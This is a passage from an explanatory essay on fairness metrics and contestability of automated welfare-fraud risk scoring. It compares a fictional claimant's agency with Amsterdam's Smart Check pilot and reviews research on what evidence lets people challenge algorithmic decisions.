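| Measure | Calculation | Ms M's agency: minority and others | Smart Check's first version: non-Dutch and Dutch |
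|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged, as a share of the group | 4% and 1.5% | 53% and 35% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 85% and 70% | 33% and 40% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 3.4% and 1.1% | 18% and 14% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to find | 3.6% and 1.1% | 44% and 26% |

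At Ms M's agency, the minority is worse off on every measure. In Amsterdam, non-Dutch applicants were worse off on three measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. If one group truly has a higher rate of errors, even a perfect model fails statistical parity, because it flags a larger share of that group. The city chose to equalise the false positive share, so that wrongful investigations would burden each group equally.

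It did this by giving some past cases more weight in training, which nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Then, in a pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications between June and August 2023, the model wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. The model also led to more investigations and was not much better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry gives September 2023 as the end date, and the city announced in November that it had stopped the project.

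The city had also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers too wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often, and the city went back to relying on them after the pilot. An audit should therefore also cover whatever would replace the model, because abandoning a biased model does not by itself make the process fair.

### What Ms M needs to contest the decision

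A group audit would not restore Ms M's benefit. To contest the decision, she needs evidence that it was wrong in her case. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that counterfactuals, LIME and anchors do not provide it. It gives the example of a borrower who learns from LIME that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. This seems absurd, but even if the model is wrong to favour the larger loan, that proves only that it misjudges someone similar to her, and its decision about her could still be correct.

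They propose three kinds of evidence that should overturn a decision by the organisation's own standards. The simplest is proof that an input was wrong. If Ms M can prove that her income report arrived on time, her score falls to 0.25, and the agency could not reject her argument without abandoning its own formula.

Another kind is relevant evidence that the model didn't use, such as the note of her phone call. The note doesn't change her score, because she did move. But the caseworker stopped her benefit for "moving without telling us", and the note shows that she had told them.

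The remaining kind is disagreement about individuals among models that are equally accurate overall. It can arise when developers make different arbitrary choices in training. Suppose the agency trained 100 such models and 65 of them would refer Ms M. Whichever answer is right, at least 35 models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 35 per cent chance of being wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues want organisations to report this minimum chance of error to the person affected. It can never exceed 50 per cent, though, so it is a better reason to have a human reviewer decide the case afresh than to clear her automatically.

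Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in data for people who have to rely on them. A counterfactual could still lead Ms M to a wrong date in her record, but only if the agency chose to give her the one about the late report. Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of changes of their own choosing. Ms M could test all three of her inputs in a minute, but someone scored by Rotterdam's model, which has 315 inputs, would first need to see the data to know what to test. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, also warn that a counterfactual is unlikely to be enough to contest a decision in court.

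Besides an explanation, Ms M needs her data, with the source and date of each input, and the full file that the assistant summarised. She also needs the error rate for cases like hers. Investigators found no fraud in 152 of the 200 referrals (76 per cent), and in 85 per cent of the referrals of people from her minority. She should get both figures so that the agency cannot choose only the one that suits it. Neither figure proves that her own claim was correct, and some of the claims without fraud may have contained honest mistakes, but both show that a referral is weak evidence of fraud.

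Finally, she needs the justification for the rule: why moving and reporting late together add 0.30, what evidence supports the threshold, and whether anyone has checked the results by group. Huang and Grote distinguish between contesting one decision, where the person has to find the error, and justifying the whole model, which is the job of its developers and the organisation that uses it. This division is sensible because Ms M cannot see the other 9,999 claimants' records. If the agency has never audited the results by group, it should not be able to answer her by saying that she has no proof of unfairness.

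Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR's right to contest solely automated decisions may already entitle people to test the model and learn how much equally good models disagree. Such access goes well beyond what the CJEU required in Dun & Bradstreet. They acknowledge that providing it would be costly and could expose trade secrets, but question whether an organisation that cannot support a challenge should automate the decision at all.

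Their three kinds of evidence can show whether the agency met its own standards, but they deliberately leave aside whether those standards are fair. Ms M could win with the note of her phone call, and the agency could still go on referring members of her minority at 2.7 times the rate of everyone else. If the audit confirms that a change of address is poor evidence when applied to members of that minority, the agency has to change the rule and reopen the cases in which it used the rule to cut their benefits, including those of people who never appealed.
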